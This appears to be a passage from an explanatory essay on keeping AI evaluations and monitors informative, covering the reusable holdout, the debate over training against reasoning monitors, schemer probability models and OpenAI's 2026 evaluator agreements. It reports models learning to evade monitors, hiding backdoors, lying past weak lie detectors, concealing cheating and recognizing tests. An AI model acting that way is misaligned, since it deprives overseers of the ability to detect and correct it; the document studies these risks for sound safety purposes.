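Good test problems take a lot of work to produce, so developers reuse them. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that reusing test data can make results look much better than they are, and proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout.

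In one simulation, an analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 held out for testing. Each example had a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no attribute could help predict the label. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was about 63% accurate on the held-out examples, although it could do no better than 50% on new data. The analyst had used the held-out examples only to check which attributes to keep, but checking 10,000 attributes revealed a great deal about those examples.

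In the remedy, the analyst gets answers only through a program that guards the hidden data. For a developer measuring validity, it would work like this:

1. The developer asks for an average, such as the share of valid traces after a change in training.
2. The program calculates this share on a set of practice problems and on the hidden problems.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the practice figure.
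4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the developer needs new hidden problems.

Suppose the threshold is about 3 percentage points. If the share is 84% on the practice problems and 83% on the hidden ones, the program returns 84%, and the developer learns only that the hidden figure is close. If the shares are 91% and 82%, the program might return 82.4%. The developer then knows that most of the apparent improvement was specific to the practice problems.

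The noise hides the effect of any single problem, so the developer can't tailor later changes to individual hidden problems. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden examples, as long as only a limited number of answers reveal a large gap. In the simulation, the method correctly estimated the useless classifier's accuracy at about 50%.

The guarantee holds only if the hidden problems are independent samples of the problems the model will face later, and if nobody learns about them except through the program. It therefore fails if a developer reads the hidden traces to find out what went wrong, or if the model's training data included the problems.

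A more important limitation for validity scores is that the method protects the sample of problems but not the scorer. If the scorer accepts traces like the invalid pen trace, it will accept them in both sets, so the two figures will agree and the program will not detect the error.

### The dispute over training on monitors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyze that method. For the pen question, they could reward the right price but not a valid reasoning trace. He argues that developers need the technique to find out when a model misbehaves, and that training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

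The rule is simple, and an outsider with access to the training code could check whether a company follows it. But taken literally, it forbids all process rewards on traces, including the ones that made Cheng and colleagues' models better at mathematics. It would still allow a developer to score a proof the model submits as its output.

The post quotes a similar warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. Both sides of the dispute can accept this description, but they disagree about how much of each effect to expect.

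*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favors training on some measures and keeping others out of training. It notes that developers already train on imperfect stand-ins for good behavior, such as ratings of outputs by people or AI judges, and credits this training with making current models mostly helpful and honest. It quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on a model's internals. He thinks the answer depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

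Bronson Schoen replies that it is important to have a detector that has not been used in training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the trace and the model's internal activations. If the developer then trains on the activations, a clean result may only mean that the model has learned to hide the problem there. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

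Nanda answers that "internals" covers many possible checks. If a simple probe (a small classifier that reads the activations) stops working, a more complex one may still work. He worries more about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so during training, because this could produce a model that no such probe can read. If the developer keeps the probe fixed, they can probably still train a new one afterwards and use it as a test, but a fixed probe is probably less effective during training.

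Validity scorers involve the same tradeoff. Shao and colleagues kept retraining their proof scorer as the prover improved, which made the scorer harder to exploit. By Nanda's reasoning, the retraining may also have left fewer mistakes that another scorer of the same design could find. Shao and colleagues avoided that problem by using contest experts.

Some experiments suggest that training on monitors can be safe if the monitors are accurate and varied enough. The post describes several, and its author had an AI model add details of the setups. In one, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put hidden backdoors into programs. When a monitor checked only the program, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When a monitor also read the reasoning trace, the model used the trace to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When the model trained against both monitors at once, it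 could no longer use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read the trace.

In another experiment, the research organization FAR used a lie detector in training. Models trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade them and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, models lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting model also helped. A later FAR study of programming tasks found concealment in the models' activations and in the justifications they wrote for cheating. However, strong penalties combined with tight limits on drift led to honest behavior.

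These results make the scorer's accuracy very important. In Kong and colleagues' tests, the leading AI graders rejected between 38% and 73% of invalid proofs, below the level at which FAR's models became honest. That threshold may not apply to invalid proofs, which differ from lies, and Kong and colleagues chose difficult proofs. Even so, the comparison gives little support for training against such graders without another safeguard.

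The post also recommends alternatives to penalizing a bad trace. A developer can repair the task, leave the trace out of training, or have a judge describe the fault in general terms and train the model on a principle based on that description. For the invalid pen trace, the principle might be to check each subtraction against the numbers written down. The judgment still shapes the model, but training on a principle puts less pressure on the model to find wording that the scorer accepts. If a developer catches a model deliberately working against it in secret, the post advises against deploying that model.

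Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the post also quotes, considers process rewards and outcome rewards acceptable separately but not together. That rule would be hard to follow when training for validity, because Cheng and colleagues' models collapsed under process rewards alone, and using known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. The DeepMind framework suggests a narrower rule of not combining rewards that conflict.

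### When training is worth losing the test

Bayes' rule shows what a developer gains and loses by training on a test:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test can improve the first factor, the prior odds that a model is aligned, but it can also reduce the second, how much a pass raises those odds. In MacDermott's example, holding the test back gives odds of 1:9 × 9, or 1:1. If training on the test makes every model pass, the second factor falls to 1 and a pass provides no information. Training is then better only if more than half of the models end up aligned, so raising the share from 10% to 20% would not be enough.

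If a developer can afford only one training run and holds the test back, the model has an 82% chance of failing, and the developer may be tempted to release it anyway. Training on the test would double the model's chance of being aligned in this example, but the developer would have no way to tell whether the training had worked.

Some tests do harm whether developers train on them or only use them to choose between models. For example, a scorer might lower a trace's score for every mistake the model admits. Honest models would then fail more often than models that never admit mistakes, so passing would be some evidence that a model hides its mistakes.

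A related model covers scheming, which means secretly working against the developers while appearing to cooperate. It sorts the AIs that training might produce into aligned AIs, schemers that a monitor catches at least some of the time, and schemers that it never catches. Suppose the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%. If training against the monitor simply eliminates the schemers it can catch, the chance of an aligned AI rises to 75%, but the chance of an undetected schemer rises to 25%.

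Training may also favor one of the remaining groups. Let *R* be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers. The chance of an undetected schemer doesn't rise only if

*R* ≥ 1 + chance of a detectable schemer ÷ chance of an aligned model

With these figures, *R* must be at least 1 + 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 3.

| Response to the monitor | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetected schemer |
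|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Discard every model that the monitor catches | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Train against the monitor, *R* = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Train against the monitor, *R* = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Train against the monitor, *R* = 1/7 | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The table assumes that a developer who discards models eventually catches every detectable schemer, so discarding gives the same result as training with *R* = 1. In the last row, MacDermott's pessimistic case, training turns every detectable schemer into an undetected one. Much of the disagreement about training on monitors is therefore about *R*.

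*R* is very hard to measure. A developer could estimate it by training against some monitors and testing with others, but only if the two groups made unrelated mistakes. Under the formula, if the monitor catches schemers in only 20% of training runs and 70% of runs produce aligned models, *R* needs to be only about 1.3. Training against the monitor is riskier when it catches schemers frequently across many separate runs, because more models might learn to evade it.

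Correcting ordinary reasoning errors in training is sensible. If a model keeps miscalculating percentages, for example, developers learn little from seeing the same mistake again. The case for keeping a monitor out of training is strongest for behavior that a model could continue while hiding it.

### Developers' rules in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for building a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe. In them, OpenAI says that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This prevents the reasoning from directly affecting the reward, but rewarding the output can still change the reasoning.

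It also doesn't address what people learn from traces between training runs. The outline of the guidelines in Mowshowitz's post includes reviewing the training data and analyzing earlier runs. If reviewers read traces for this, their judgments can still shape the next model's tasks. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they apparently don't restrict how developers select traces for a new model to imitate. Mowshowitz calls the full version a good list to aim for, but he doubts that following all of it would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system.

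A rule about graders also works only if the code enforces it. After accidentally grading reasoning traces in reinforcement learning, OpenAI wrote in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it still aims to avoid doing so and is working on better ways to prevent accidents. Redwood Research argues that, after an earlier error in training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that traces could not reach its reward code again.

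Automated searches, like the one OpenAI ran on its past training runs, can find graders that received traces by mistake. A search run during training can stop the exposure early instead of only revealing it afterwards. These searches are unlikely to flag an answer that repeats part of the model's reasoning, because the grader is supposed to read the answer.

Developers also use measurements that don't enter the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Training can't directly exploit a scorer's mistakes if its scores don't enter the reward. But whenever developers continue, roll back or change a run because of the results, some information from the measurements still influences training. A held-out scorer from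 the same family of models as the grader may also overlook the same errors.

A held-out test can also fail because the model recognizes it as a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Mowshowitz reports that, according to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, which he says could already do so without mentioning it.

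OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking this awareness of being tested and setting thresholds that block a model from proceeding. A threshold can stop a company from relying on tests that the model has recognized. Using the threshold once, to decide whether to reject a model, passes at most one bit of information to training. But if the company measures awareness through remarks in the trace and keeps adjusting the training until those remarks become rare, it may end up with a model that recognizes tests without saying so.

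Outside evaluators address a different weakness, which is that a company running its own tests can choose which results to publish. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in its system for monitoring AI agents, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI could also redact the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

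On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes in detail:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such behavior would be detectable.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and the results of OpenAI's own monitoring.
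- **Transluce** will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyze the internals of models to monitor and debug training.

Apollo's work is most directly relevant to whether traces remain informative, because its researchers will have access to training data and records of changes to the training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to select only the results it likes.

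Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. This may well make the models safer, but it is not a held-out evaluation, because the results are meant to influence training. If OpenAI fixes a fault that Goodfire found, someone will need a different test to tell whether the fault is gone or only harder to detect.

The agreements fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators cannot see the company's internal Slack messages and can speak to only some of its staff. He adds that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which include keeping traces away from graders.
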